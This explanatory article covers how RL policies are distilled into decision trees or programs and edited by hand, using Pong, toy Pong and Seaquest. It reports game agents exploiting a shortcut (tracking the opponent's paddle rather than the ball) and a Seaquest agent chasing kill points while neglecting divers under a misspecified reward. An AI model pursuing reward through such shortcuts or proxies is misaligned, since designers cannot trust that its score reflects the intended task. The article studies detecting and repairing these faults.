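# Editing reinforcement learning policies by hand after they are turned into decision trees or programs

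## What is a learned policy, and what does it mean to edit one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a score for the result of each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. In most modern systems a neural network computes that rule, and nobody can read it from the network's parameters. Researchers have therefore found ways to copy such policies into decision trees or short programs, or to learn them in that form from the start, so that a person can read them and change them by hand.

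A hand edit can fix one fault in an otherwise good policy without training a new one, which takes hours of computing even for a simple video game. If the policy is twenty lines of code, the repair may be one line. It is harder to tell whether that repair will last once the policy starts learning again.

### Pong as a learning problem

The video game Pong is simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms. The agent controls the right paddle and a built-in opponent controls the left, and both paddles move only up and down. A player scores a point when the ball gets past the other player's paddle. The first to 21 points wins, so the agent's final margin ranges from −21 to +21.

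The *state* is what the agent observes at each moment. An agent that plays from the screen usually receives the last four frames in greyscale, each 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. It needs several frames because a single one doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Other agents receive a short list of object coordinates, such as Ball.x, Ball.y, Player.y and Enemy.y. The useful *actions* are moving up, moving down and doing nothing. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) describes the *reward* as +1 when the ball leaves the screen on the opponent's side, −1 when it leaves on the agent's side, and 0 at every other step.

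An agent that cared only about the next reward would learn nothing from all those zeros. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With the common value of 0.99, a point that the agent wins 60 steps from now adds about 0.55 to the current return. The agent rarely wins points early in training. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that this is because the opponent easily catches flat shots, and only a ball struck with the outer three pixels at either end of the 16-pixel paddle flies steeply enough to beat it. They measured that an agent pressing buttons at random won a point about once every 2,230 steps.

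A policy $\pi$ maps each state $s$ to an action, or to a probability for each action. Two families of algorithms for learning one will recur. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjust the network so that actions which led to a better return than expected become more probable. Value-based methods such as DQN (the deep Q-network) estimate the return that follows each action and pick the action with the highest estimate. The quantity they estimate is

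$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\right],$$

the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, plus the discounted value of carrying on with the policy from the next state $s'$.

### From weights to tests that a person can read

A neural policy is a long chain of arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adds the products and passes on the result. Delfosse and colleagues use a small network, with two layers of 64 units, for agents that receive lists of objects. The connections between those two layers alone have 4,096 weights, and a single decision uses many of them.

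Suppose someone wants this network to stop reacting to the opponent's paddle. They can easily find the weights that lead out of Enemy.y and set them to zero, which removes the influence of that input. But training tuned all the other weights with the input present, and no weight corresponds to an instruction like "follow the ball instead" that a person could write in. In a network that works from pixels, even this crude edit isn't available, because the paddle occupies different pixels from one frame to the next. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) cites a related theoretical result by Barceló and co-authors. Certain questions about why a decision tree decided as it did can be answered in polynomial time, meaning time that stays manageable as the model grows, but the same questions about a multi-layer network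 cannot, at least under the usual assumptions of complexity theory.

A decision tree replaces the arithmetic with a sequence of yes-or-no tests. The state enters at the top, each answer selects a branch, and the leaf at the end of the branch holds the action. The following made-up tree for Pong has three tests. Its coordinates run from −1 to 1, with x increasing from left to right and y from top to bottom. NOOP is Atari's name for doing nothing.

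```
Ball.x <= 0 ?
├─ yes: NOOP
└─ no:  Player.y - Enemy.y > 0.1 ?
        ├─ yes: UP
        └─ no:  Player.y - Enemy.y < -0.1 ?
                ├─ yes: DOWN
                └─ no:  NOOP
```

The same policy as code:

```
if Ball.x <= 0:
    return "NOOP"
elif Player.y - Enemy.y > 0.1:
    return "UP"
elif Player.y - Enemy.y < -0.1:
    return "DOWN"
else:
    return "NOOP"
```

Suppose the ball is at x = 0.4, the agent's paddle is at y = 0.5 and the opponent's paddle is at y = 0.1. The first test fails because the ball is in the right half. The difference between the paddles' y values is 0.4, which is more than 0.1, so the policy moves the agent's paddle up.

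The policy steers towards the height of the opponent's paddle and never checks Ball.y, the height of the ball. A reader can find that fault without watching a game, and can tell in advance that a repair would affect only states with the ball in the right half. Real extracted policies are less tidy. The Pong program that Kohler and colleagues print has six conditional tests and scores 15.5. Five of the tests involve the ball, and one compares Enemy.y with a threshold.

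### The Pong shortcut

That one test shows a fault that many Pong agents share. The fault, called a *shortcut*, is a decision rule that earns reward in training by relying on a feature that only happens to appear alongside the right one. An earlier case came from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent should reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2022, trained agents ignored it and still headed for the end of the level.

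In Pong, the accompanying feature is the opponent's paddle. The opponent follows a fixed rule, moving down if the ball is below its paddle and up if the ball is above, with a small delay. The paddle's height on the screen therefore nearly matches the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every tenth frame and found a Pearson correlation of 99.6%. Spearman's coefficient, which compares only rank order, was 99.5%. Random play may raise these correlations a little, since a good player wins points by sending the ball where the opponent's paddle is not. Still, for most of a rally, either height can stand in for the other.

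They found this by reading a tree. Their agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottlenecks Agents), first list the objects on the screen, then compute relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and choose an action from those relations. A small network chooses the action during training, and a rule-extraction method afterwards turns the network into a tree. On the poster for the work, Delfosse and colleagues print the path through the tree for one Pong state. The path tests the vertical distance between ball and paddle several times, then tests whether the *opponent's* paddle is more than 8 pixels away vertically, and ends in the action UP. They looked at how the opponent moves only after seeing this. They also suggest that training might favour the opponent's paddle over the ball because the game's rendering makes the ball flicker, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal.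 This is a plausible guess, but they did not test it separately.

The paper calls the behaviour previously unknown. It was the first to demonstrate it, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* had suggested a similar idea in 2021. Agents in the 2021 study trained in a custom version of Pong against two opponents, one that tracked the ball only while it was approaching and one that tracked it all the time, as Atari's does. Agents that faced the constant tracker did better, often reaching 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations. The study's explanation was that they used the opponent's paddle as an additional indicator of where the ball was.

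A policy may not depend on a suspicious line in its tree, so Delfosse and colleagues tested for this by changing the game. In their NoEnemy version, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. The pixel network and the SCoBots had comfortably beaten the ordinary game, with average scores of 16.4 and 17.2, but in this version they scored about the same as random play. A DQN agent failed in the same way.

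Hiding the opponent, though, might make a network fail simply because it was never trained on pictures with an empty left edge. The LazyEnemy version leaves everything visible and breaks only the correlation. The opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent has hit it back. Atari's source code is not public, so Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, produced this effect by writing to the console's memory while the game ran. Whenever the ball was flying towards the agent, they overwrote the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. They then tested six kinds of agent, all trained only on ordinary Pong. The scores below are interquartile means, which are averages over the middle half of the games.

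| Algorithm | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN (a DQN variant) | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN (a DQN variant) | 19 | −18 |
| C51 (value-based, predicts a distribution of returns) | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA (policy-gradient, with distributed training) | 9 | 6 |

PPO agents can play LazyEnemy well if they train on it, so it is not just a harder game than ordinary Pong. In *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), the collection of modified Atari games that includes LazyEnemy, PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 on that game and −12.6 on LazyEnemy, while PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start scored 18.1 on it. People also cope with the change. In the user study by Blüml and colleagues, players who had practised on ordinary Pong did better on LazyEnemy.

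A score of −12.6 is roughly a loss by 21 points to 8, but random play in the same version gets −20.1, so the agents evidently made some use of the ball as well. IMPALA's score hardly dropped, and its confidence intervals in the two versions overlap, so not every learner comes to rely on the shortcut in Pong. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's correction for outdated experience or its distributed data collection may be responsible, but they ran no experiment that isolates either. LazyEnemy has become a standard test, and *JAXtari* (2026), a suite of Atari-style games, includes it among its Pong modifications.

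Nobody had caught this with the usual diagnostic tools. The standard one is the importance map, which colours the parts of the screen that most affect the network's choice. For Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. A competent player would also attend to these, because aiming a shot past the opponent requires knowing where the opponent is. The map looks the same whether the network uses the opponent's paddle to pick a target or to guess the height of the ball. It shows where the relevant information is but not how the network combines it, which a test such as Player.y − Enemy.y > 0.1 makes explicit.

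A shortcut differs from a misspecified reward, although both can produce an agent that scores well and behaves badly. A policy that uses a shortcut is rewarded for what the designers want, such as winning at Pong, but gets that reward by a method that fails once the accompanying feature changes. A misspecified reward favors behavior the designers don't want. In the Atari game Kangaroo, for example, punching monkeys on the bottom floor yields more points than climbing up to rescue the joey.

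### Three requests behind the word "edit"

A request to edit a policy like the Pong tree may mean any of three things, which differ in how much learning they involve.

The simplest edit is to change the readable copy, as Kohler and colleagues did when they replaced Enemy.y with Ball.y in their Pong program. This requires no further learning, and the change lasts until someone alters the program again. But the *teacher*, the neural network whose actions the copy imitates, still has the shortcut. Anyone who repeats the *distillation*, the fitting of a simple policy to the teacher's actions, may well get the old line back.

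A person can also change which inputs the policy may use, for example by removing Enemy.y from the permitted list. In the three-test tree, this removes one side of two comparisons, so the policy won't work until a person or an algorithm fills the gaps. Delfosse and colleagues, for instance, removed the opponent from the inputs and trained an agent without it. Unlike rewriting a line, the restriction excludes every rule that mentions Enemy.y, including rules nobody has thought of yet, but it does not specify which rule the policy should use.

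The most demanding request is to change the policy and then train it again. Retraining can be useful because thresholds that suited the opponent's paddle may be slightly off for the ball, and the edited policy may have to adapt if the game changes later. But a learning algorithm that can adjust thresholds may also be able to undo the edit. In ordinary Pong, a policy that follows the paddle and one that follows the ball collect nearly the same reward, so the reward alone does little to preserve the edit. The person making the request therefore also has to decide which parts of the policy can change during training.

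## How is a network turned into a decision tree, and which parts can a person change?

The usual way to get an editable tree is to distil it from a neural network, called the teacher. The obvious method, fitting a tree to a record of every state the teacher met while playing and the action it chose, tends to produce trees that play badly, because the record contains only situations that a good player gets into.

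### Learning from the copy's own mistakes

In a good teacher's games of Pong, the paddle is almost always close to where the ball will arrive. The recorded list therefore has hardly any examples with the paddle at the wrong end of the screen. Sooner or later the tree picks a wrong action and the paddle ends up in such a position. With no example to guide the tree there, more mistakes follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose that the copy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the teacher $\pi^*$ in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the teacher visits, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. The copy's total cost $J$ over $T$ steps then satisfies

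$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

In a game of 1,000 steps, if a policy disagrees with its teacher in one of every 1,000 states, the extra loss can reach 1,000, the most any policy can lose. So 99.9% agreement with the teacher doesn't rule out the largest possible loss, and in some problems the loss does grow this fast.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The copy plays, and the teacher only supplies the action it would have taken in each state that the copy reaches. The program adds these pairs to all the earlier data, refits the copy and repeats. The copy now learns from the positions that its own mistakes lead to. If $\varepsilon$ is the rate of disagreement in those states, the bound becomes

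$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small. With $u = 5$, the extra cost in the example is at most 5. But if one slip loses the game, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled about 40,000 small policies from existing networks. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger produced better copies than training on the teacher's own games did.

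### VIPER

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama presented in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), is a version of DAgger for decision trees that takes account of how much each mistake costs. It works in rounds:

1. The current tree plays several games. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the teacher plays.
2. The teacher supplies its action for every state visited.
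3. The program adds these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. It draws a new training set from the data, picking states more often if a mistake there would be expensive.
5. It fits a new tree to that set.

After the last round, the program keeps whichever tree did best in validation. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 games each.

The weight in step 4 is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

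the return from following the teacher in state $s$, minus the return after the worst possible action there. Two Pong states with invented values show the effect:

| State | Q(UP) | Q(NOOP) | Q(DOWN) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far away and flying towards the opponent | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Ball about to pass just above the paddle | 0.60 | −0.90 | −0.95 | 1.55 |

The program draws the second state about 78 times as often as the first. The tree-fitting algorithm, CART, doesn't use rewards. It tries every input and every threshold, keeps the split that leaves the actions on each side most uniform, and then repeats the process on each side. CART counts every copy of a state, so the repeated draws make it place its tests where errors do more harm.

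Counting how often a policy disagrees with its teacher can rank two policies in the wrong order. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a corridor with a large reward below one state near the left end and a slightly smaller reward at the right end. The teacher walks left and then steps down. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the teacher only at the step down but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. VIPER's weight only roughly corrects for this, because it uses the worst action in a state rather than the one the tree would choose.

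Some teachers, including those trained with PPO, have no Q-values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives each action, so the most weight goes to states where one action is much more probable than another. This is a weaker guide to which states matter, because a network can give one action a high probability even when the choice makes little difference. Kohler and colleagues left PPO teachers out of the weighted method in their comparison.

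The weighting makes a large difference to size. These are the smallest Pong trees that reached a given score, counting both tests and leaves as nodes:

| Score (maximum 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

### Which states each edit affects

Bastani and colleagues also built a toy version of Pong, which is convenient for looking at edits. The paddle moves left or right along the bottom of the screen, and a wall replaces the opponent. The player loses when the paddle misses the ball. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high. In the following invented tree, y is the height of the ball and d is how far the ball is to the right of the paddle's centre.

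```
1. y <= 10 ?
├─ yes: 2. d <= -2 ?
│        ├─ yes: LEFT
│        └─ no:  3. d <= 2 ?
│                 ├─ yes: STAY
│                 └─ no:  RIGHT
└─ no:  STAY
```

An edit to one node can directly change the action only in states that reach the node. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, by Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), has an exact definition of these states. All states reach the root. Of the states that reach a node $n$, those that pass its test go to the left child and the others go to the right child:

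$$S(\text{left}) = \{s \in S(n) : s \text{ passes the test at } n\}, \qquad S(\text{right}) = S(n) \setminus S(\text{left}).$$

Every state therefore ends up in exactly one leaf. For the toy tree, this gives:

| Edit | Example | States in which the action changes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, low in the tree | Test 3 becomes d <= 1 | Ball in the lower half, d between 1 and 2: STAY becomes RIGHT |
| Threshold, at the root | Test 1 becomes y <= 14 | Ball at a height between 10 and 14 and not roughly over the paddle: STAY becomes LEFT or RIGHT |
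| Tested feature | Test 1 asks if the ball is falling | Ball high and falling, or low and rising, and not roughly over the paddle |
| Leaf action | RIGHT becomes STAY | Ball in the lower half, d above 2 |
| New top-level test | If the ball is within 2 units of the right wall, go RIGHT; otherwise use the old tree | Ball near the right wall, where the old tree gave LEFT or STAY |
| Deleted branch | RIGHT replaces test 3 and both its leaves | Ball in the lower half, d between −2 and 2: STAY becomes RIGHT |

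Edits near the root usually affect more states than edits near the leaves. But a person can add a new test at the root that applies to as few states as they like, without having to understand the tree below it.

The table shows only an edit's immediate effect. A different action leads to different later states, so an edit also changes how often the policy visits the other leaves. With the root threshold at 14, for example, the paddle starts moving earlier and is more often in place by the time the ball is low. An edit may also lead the game into states that were rare when VIPER fitted the tree, where the leaves are based on few examples. DAgger was designed to solve this problem, which is also why anyone who edits a tree has to test the whole policy again.

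### A repair with a proof

Bastani and colleagues did this with a 31-node tree (15 tests and 16 leaves) that VIPER extracted for toy Pong. In 50 games of up to 250 steps each, the tree never lost the ball.

They then used Z3, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or shows that none exist. The ball moves in straight lines and the tree is a set of thresholds, so linear inequalities can describe both exactly. They had Z3 check whether the ball could start in the upper half of the screen and fail to return there within 40 steps. If no such start exists, the ball will keep returning to the upper half, so the tree never loses. The proof assumes perfect bounces and a minimum vertical speed.

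Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network didn't fail from this starting position, so the copying introduced the fault, although the network may have had other faults that nobody could check for.

Bastani and colleagues read through the failed game and found a region of states where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one top-level node that picks a safer action there and ran Z3 again. It found no counterexample, which proves that the edited tree never loses the toy game and that the edit created no new failure elsewhere. The checks took just under five seconds in total. The repair exists only in the tree, so running VIPER again would start from the unedited teacher.

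They also removed the failure by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9, and they confirmed this with Z3. But this changes the task, not the policy. The tree still picks the bad action, which the longer paddle makes harmless. An engineer designing a machine and its controller together may have that option, but someone who has to play a fixed game doesn't.

Such a proof needs an exact model of the game and a precise definition of failure. Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong, so for that game they could only check how far the inputs can shift before the tree's action changes. A policy that relies on a shortcut could also be proved correct. For example, if the model includes the ordinary opponent, a policy that follows the opponent's paddle might never lose.

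They ended by asking whether a program could make such repairs automatically. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) later built one for Boolean circuits, not trees, in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Their controllers divide the possible inputs into small boxes and assign one action to each box, much as the leaves of a tree do. When the safety check fails, the program looks for a better action for the box where the failure occurs. Sometimes no action there can prevent the failure, as when a car is going too fast to brake in time, so the program tries to change an earlier action. It then repeats the safety check.

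In a cruise-control task, this repaired all five controllers by changing about 8% of the boxes. Retraining the same kind of controller on its failures also produced a certified result, but changed about 97% of the boxes. A direct edit can evidently change much less of a controller than further training does, at least when a person can state the fault precisely.

Software can also propose edits without proof. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an automatic reviewer found a branch that made a cooking agent pick up a dish too early. Revising the tree raised the average score from 160.0 to 186.7.

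### A Pong tree that cannot see the opponent

The 769-node tree for Atari Pong averaged a perfect score of 21 over 50 games. Its inputs were the ball's position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the agent's own paddle. The inputs did not include the opponent, so the tree could not use the shortcut of tracking it.

The teacher was a DQN that took the whole screen as input, so it may well have relied on the opponent's paddle, as later DQN agents did. VIPER could still copy its actions from the position of the ball, because the ball and the opponent's paddle are at nearly the same height in ordinary play. If the teacher did rely on the paddle, the choice of inputs kept that shortcut out of the copy before anyone knew it existed. This is an inference rather than a measured result, because Bastani and colleagues published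 six years before *HackAtari* introduced the LazyEnemy test.

### When a tree is too large to edit

A tree of 769 nodes has 384 tests, and few people will read them all. The tree is likely this large partly because each test looks at a single input. To find out whether the ball is above the paddle, such a tree needs a series of thresholds, such as testing whether the ball is below 22 when the paddle is below 20, then whether the ball is below 26 when the paddle is below 24. Tests that compare two inputs, like those in the Pong program mentioned earlier, avoid this. The thresholds also make editing harder, because a person who wants the paddle to "aim slightly higher" would have to change dozens of them. Adding a test at the top of the tree, as in the toy Pong repair, avoids those changes, but only for a region that is easy to describe.

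Harder tasks produce larger trees. For a simulated running robot, VIPER needed 9,757 nodes. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 tests per agent at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. The tree in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) has only 99 tests, but it matches the teacher's first choice in 78.3% of test states, so anyone who edits it starts with a policy that already differs from the teacher.

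Kohler and colleagues measure two kinds of readability without human readers. They use the time a computer needs to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. To compare policies fairly, they first "unfold" each one into plain Python, with every multiplication and comparison written out in sequence. Trees choose actions quickly because each decision follows only one branch, but a small neural network can take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

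An editor needs both kinds, because following one path is enough to find out why the policy failed in a known state, but checking that no other branch has the same fault requires reading the whole tree. The best type of policy also varied by task. Trees offered the best trade-off between score and readability in Pong, while a small network did in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs in the version tested.

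Another measure is the average number of conditions that a policy checks per decision. In a Seaquest example from *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026), this number falls from 23.56 to 3 or fewer. But the shorter policy only chooses between skills, which neural networks carry out. A person can edit when the agent surfaces for air but not how it steers, so a low count may just mean that the complicated part is in the networks.

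Readability also depends on the reader. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study in which 231 participants generally predicted an agent's actions better from a tree than from a text. Participants with little computer science experience did better with a reworded text.

There is less evidence on whether people can improve a tree by editing it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people in five groups of ten played a cooking game with a computer partner. One group could edit the partner's tree between rounds by adding or removing tests, choosing other features and changing the actions at the leaves. The trees were small, starting with two or three leaves, and the interface allowed no more than 16.

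In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the small tree reached higher scores than those who could only look at it. Looking at the tree without editing it brought no measurable benefit. People who already knew decision trees improved more. In a second kitchen, where the two players had to cooperate, no group improved significantly over the rounds, and a neural-network partner did better than all the trees. Ratings of the editor ranged from good to poor.

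### Making the tree smaller

Some ways of shrinking a tree don't change the policy. If a branch already requires y to be at most 10, a later test on that branch of whether y is at most 14 is always true, so it can be removed. Paleja and colleagues cleaned their trees this way before showing them to anyone.

Capping the size while VIPER runs is riskier. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) limited trees to seven tests and compared VIPER with a solver that searches directly for the small tree with the highest return. On a 12-by-12 grid of ice with holes, VIPER scored 0.19 and the solver 0.68, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal. Some of VIPER's leaves copied the teacher in a part of the grid that the small tree's policy never reached. Given two hours, the solver did at least as well as VIPER on 11 of 13 tasks.

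A slightly worse policy can fit in a much smaller tree. In a small maze described by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4, while a tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. On a much larger problem, their method cut a tree from 236 tests to 22 while losing less than 1% of the performance. But both solvers need a complete model of the environment, which is rarely available for a video game.

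Pruning only requires that the policy can be run. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, treat each removal as an edit that has to pass a test, and they log every accepted one. Their program counts how often the policy visits each node and removes a batch of the least visited, 32 at first for a tree with 1,024 leaves. It then runs the policy again. If the score is too low, the program splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, until it has found the nodes that matter. It also merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action. The lowest acceptable score is

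$$R_{\min} = \min\big(\max(R_{\text{last}} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_{\text{base}} - \Delta\big).$$

Here $R_{\text{last}}$ is the score after the previous accepted edit, $R_{\text{base}}$ is the score of the original tree, $\Delta$ is the largest drop allowed in one step, and $\Phi$ is an absolute floor. Suppose the original tree scores 200, $\Delta$ is 10 and $\Phi$ is 140. The first pruned tree must score at least 190. If it scores 193, the next one must score at least 183, and no tree may score below 140. If pruning improves the policy and raises the score to 215, the outer minimum sets the next tree's threshold at 190 instead of 205.

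Ringer and Tokic tested this on ten control tasks. Some trees were much worse than their teachers before any pruning, such as the one for the running robot, which scored 5,023 against 8,898. On most tasks the score fell slowly as the tree shrank and then dropped sharply below a certain size. The pole-balancing task CartPole needed only six leaves. Selected steps for the version of LunarLander with continuous controls, where 200 counts as solved, show a less regular course:

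| Leaves | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves does better than the one with 126, so stopping at the first bad result would have missed the smaller tree. Scores also vary between games with a standard deviation of 120. An average over 100 games therefore has a standard error of 12, so a tree can pass or fail a limit of 10 points by luck.

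The choice of games in the reward test is a larger problem for someone who wants to remove a shortcut. In ordinary Pong, the policy would almost never visit a branch that handles a motionless opponent, so deleting that branch would not lower the score. Pruning would keep a node that tests Enemy.y if the policy used it constantly. It could even delete the node that Bastani and colleagues added to their toy Pong tree, since 50 games without it had shown no loss. Ringer and Tokic didn't try their method on Pong, but anyone who does would need to include games like LazyEnemy in the reward test and repeat any proof after pruning.

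## Can changing a few lines remove a shortcut?

In one documented case, changing a single variable name removed a shortcut. Kohler and colleagues replaced Enemy.y with Ball.y in a short Pong program. The edited program played ordinary Pong about as well as before, and it no longer did badly in LazyEnemy, a version in which the opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the agent. The program came from INTERPRETER, a distillation method that Kohler and colleagues presented at a European workshop in October 2024. They also edited programs for two other Atari games, Seaquest and Tennis, but neither edit removed a shortcut. They did not train any of the three programs further after editing them.

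### How INTERPRETER keeps its programs short

A test in INTERPRETER can compare a threshold with either a single feature, as in VIPER's trees, or the difference between two features, as in `Player.y − Ball.y <= −0.59`. Before fitting a tree with CART, the method adds the differences $s_i - s_j$ to each recorded state as extra features. Researchers call trees with difference tests oblique because these tests split the state space diagonally rather than parallel to an axis. In the Atari games, no tree limited to single-feature tests came close to its teacher's performance at the sizes Kohler and colleagues tried. VIPER's perfect Pong tree used only single-feature tests, but it had 769 nodes.

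The number of differences grows with the square of the number of features. Seaquest has 172 features in this version, which makes 14,706 pairs. Each run fits ten trees and collects 10,000 states for each, so by the last round the table would hold about 1.5 billion numbers. INTERPRETER therefore drops every feature that never changes, such as the horizontal positions of the two paddles in Pong. In Seaquest this leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs. Kohler and colleagues report a large gain in score from this step, though part of the gain is due to their counting any run that ran out of memory as random play. The step does not remove shortcuts, because a feature like Enemy.y changes all the time and is therefore kept.

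The rest of the method follows DAgger or VIPER's weighted version of it. INTERPRETER keeps the best of the ten trees, turns each test into a Python if-else statement and merges branches that lead to the same action. The whole process takes a few minutes on a laptop processor. In Pong, the weighted and unweighted versions gave equally good trees of the same size, which contradicts the large difference Bastani and colleagues found. Kohler and colleagues suggest that weighting may help less when the teacher has no well-estimated Q-values, when tests can use differences, or when tree size is limited by the number of leaves instead of depth.

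With 16 nodes, some programs beat their teachers in Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the teacher in six of eight Atari games. Kohler and colleagues call the scores in the other two comparable, but they also report that no program of this size matched the teacher in Tennis. On simulated robots, the method worked for HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed for Walker2d and Hopper. Matching a teacher also shows little if the teacher plays badly. In Seaquest, PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained similarly scored 837, while a human player scored 20,182.

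### The edit in Pong

This is the Pong program, drawn as a tree. Atari's commands RIGHT and LEFT move the paddle up and down, so the drawing labels them UP and DOWN.

```
Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.59 ?
├─ yes: Ball.x <= -0.61 ?
│        ├─ yes: UP
│        └─ no:  Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.81 ?
│                 ├─ yes: DOWN
│                 └─ no:  NOOP
└─ no:  Ball.x <= 0.05 ?
         ├─ yes: Enemy.y <= 0.25 ?     (edited: Ball.y <= 0.25)
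         │        ├─ yes: DOWN
         │        └─ no:  UP
         └─ no:  Ball.x - Ball.y > -0.20
                 and Player.y - Ball.y > -0.43 ?
                  ├─ yes: UP
                  └─ no:  NOOP
```

The test on Enemy.y matters only while the ball is roughly in the left half of the screen. If y counts from the top of the screen, as is usual, this branch moves the paddle down when the opponent is high and up when the opponent is low, perhaps to prepare for a shot that bounces off the wall. After the edit, it responds to the ball's height in the same way. A reader can see from the code that the opponent no longer affects the paddle, but would have to run the program in games to find out whether the new test works well.

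The edit changes the action only when one of the two heights is above 0.25 and the other is not, which is rare in ordinary play. Assuming both heights follow a normal distribution on the same scale, with the 99.6% correlation that Delfosse and colleagues measured, the old and new tests would disagree in roughly 3% of the states that reach them. Kohler and colleagues describe the ordinary score as equivalent after the edit, but with so few disagreements it would probably have stayed equivalent even if the edit had been useless. The evidence that the edit worked comes from LazyEnemy, where it prevented the drop in score.

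This is still one edit to one program, made by people who knew which variable to look for. Ranking the inputs by importance would not have helped them find it, because the distance between the paddle and the ball ranked first. Once they knew the variable, though, the edit took very little work. Delfosse and colleagues had removed the same shortcut by training a new agent without the opponent, and their agents took about 7.5 hours each to train on average.

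### One added line in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots at enemies and picks up divers. According to the manual, the goal is to rescue divers, but Kohler and colleagues report that the game rewards the agent for killing enemies and not for each diver it saves. The program's code reflects these rewards, since 12 of its 14 comparisons involve a shark and every action except DOWNLEFT fires a shot. The agent collects divers but rarely brings them to the surface.

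Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of the program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

The fault here was a misspecified reward, not a shortcut. The unedited program did what it was rewarded for, and it would keep ignoring the divers no matter how reliable its inputs were. The new rule overrides that behaviour without changing the reward.

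Kohler and colleagues give no game score for the edited program, and the edit could have raised or lowered it. Whenever the condition holds, the submarine rises without shooting, so it earns fewer points from shooting. But surfacing also renews the air supply, so games may last longer. The 98.5% figure also doesn't distinguish a policy that saves one diver from one that saves ten.

As printed, the condition checks a diver's horizontal position, not whether the submarine has a diver on board, and Kohler and colleagues don't explain how the two are connected. If they merely tend to occur together, the repair itself relies on a shortcut. A test could place a diver in view of an empty submarine and see whether the submarine still surfaces.

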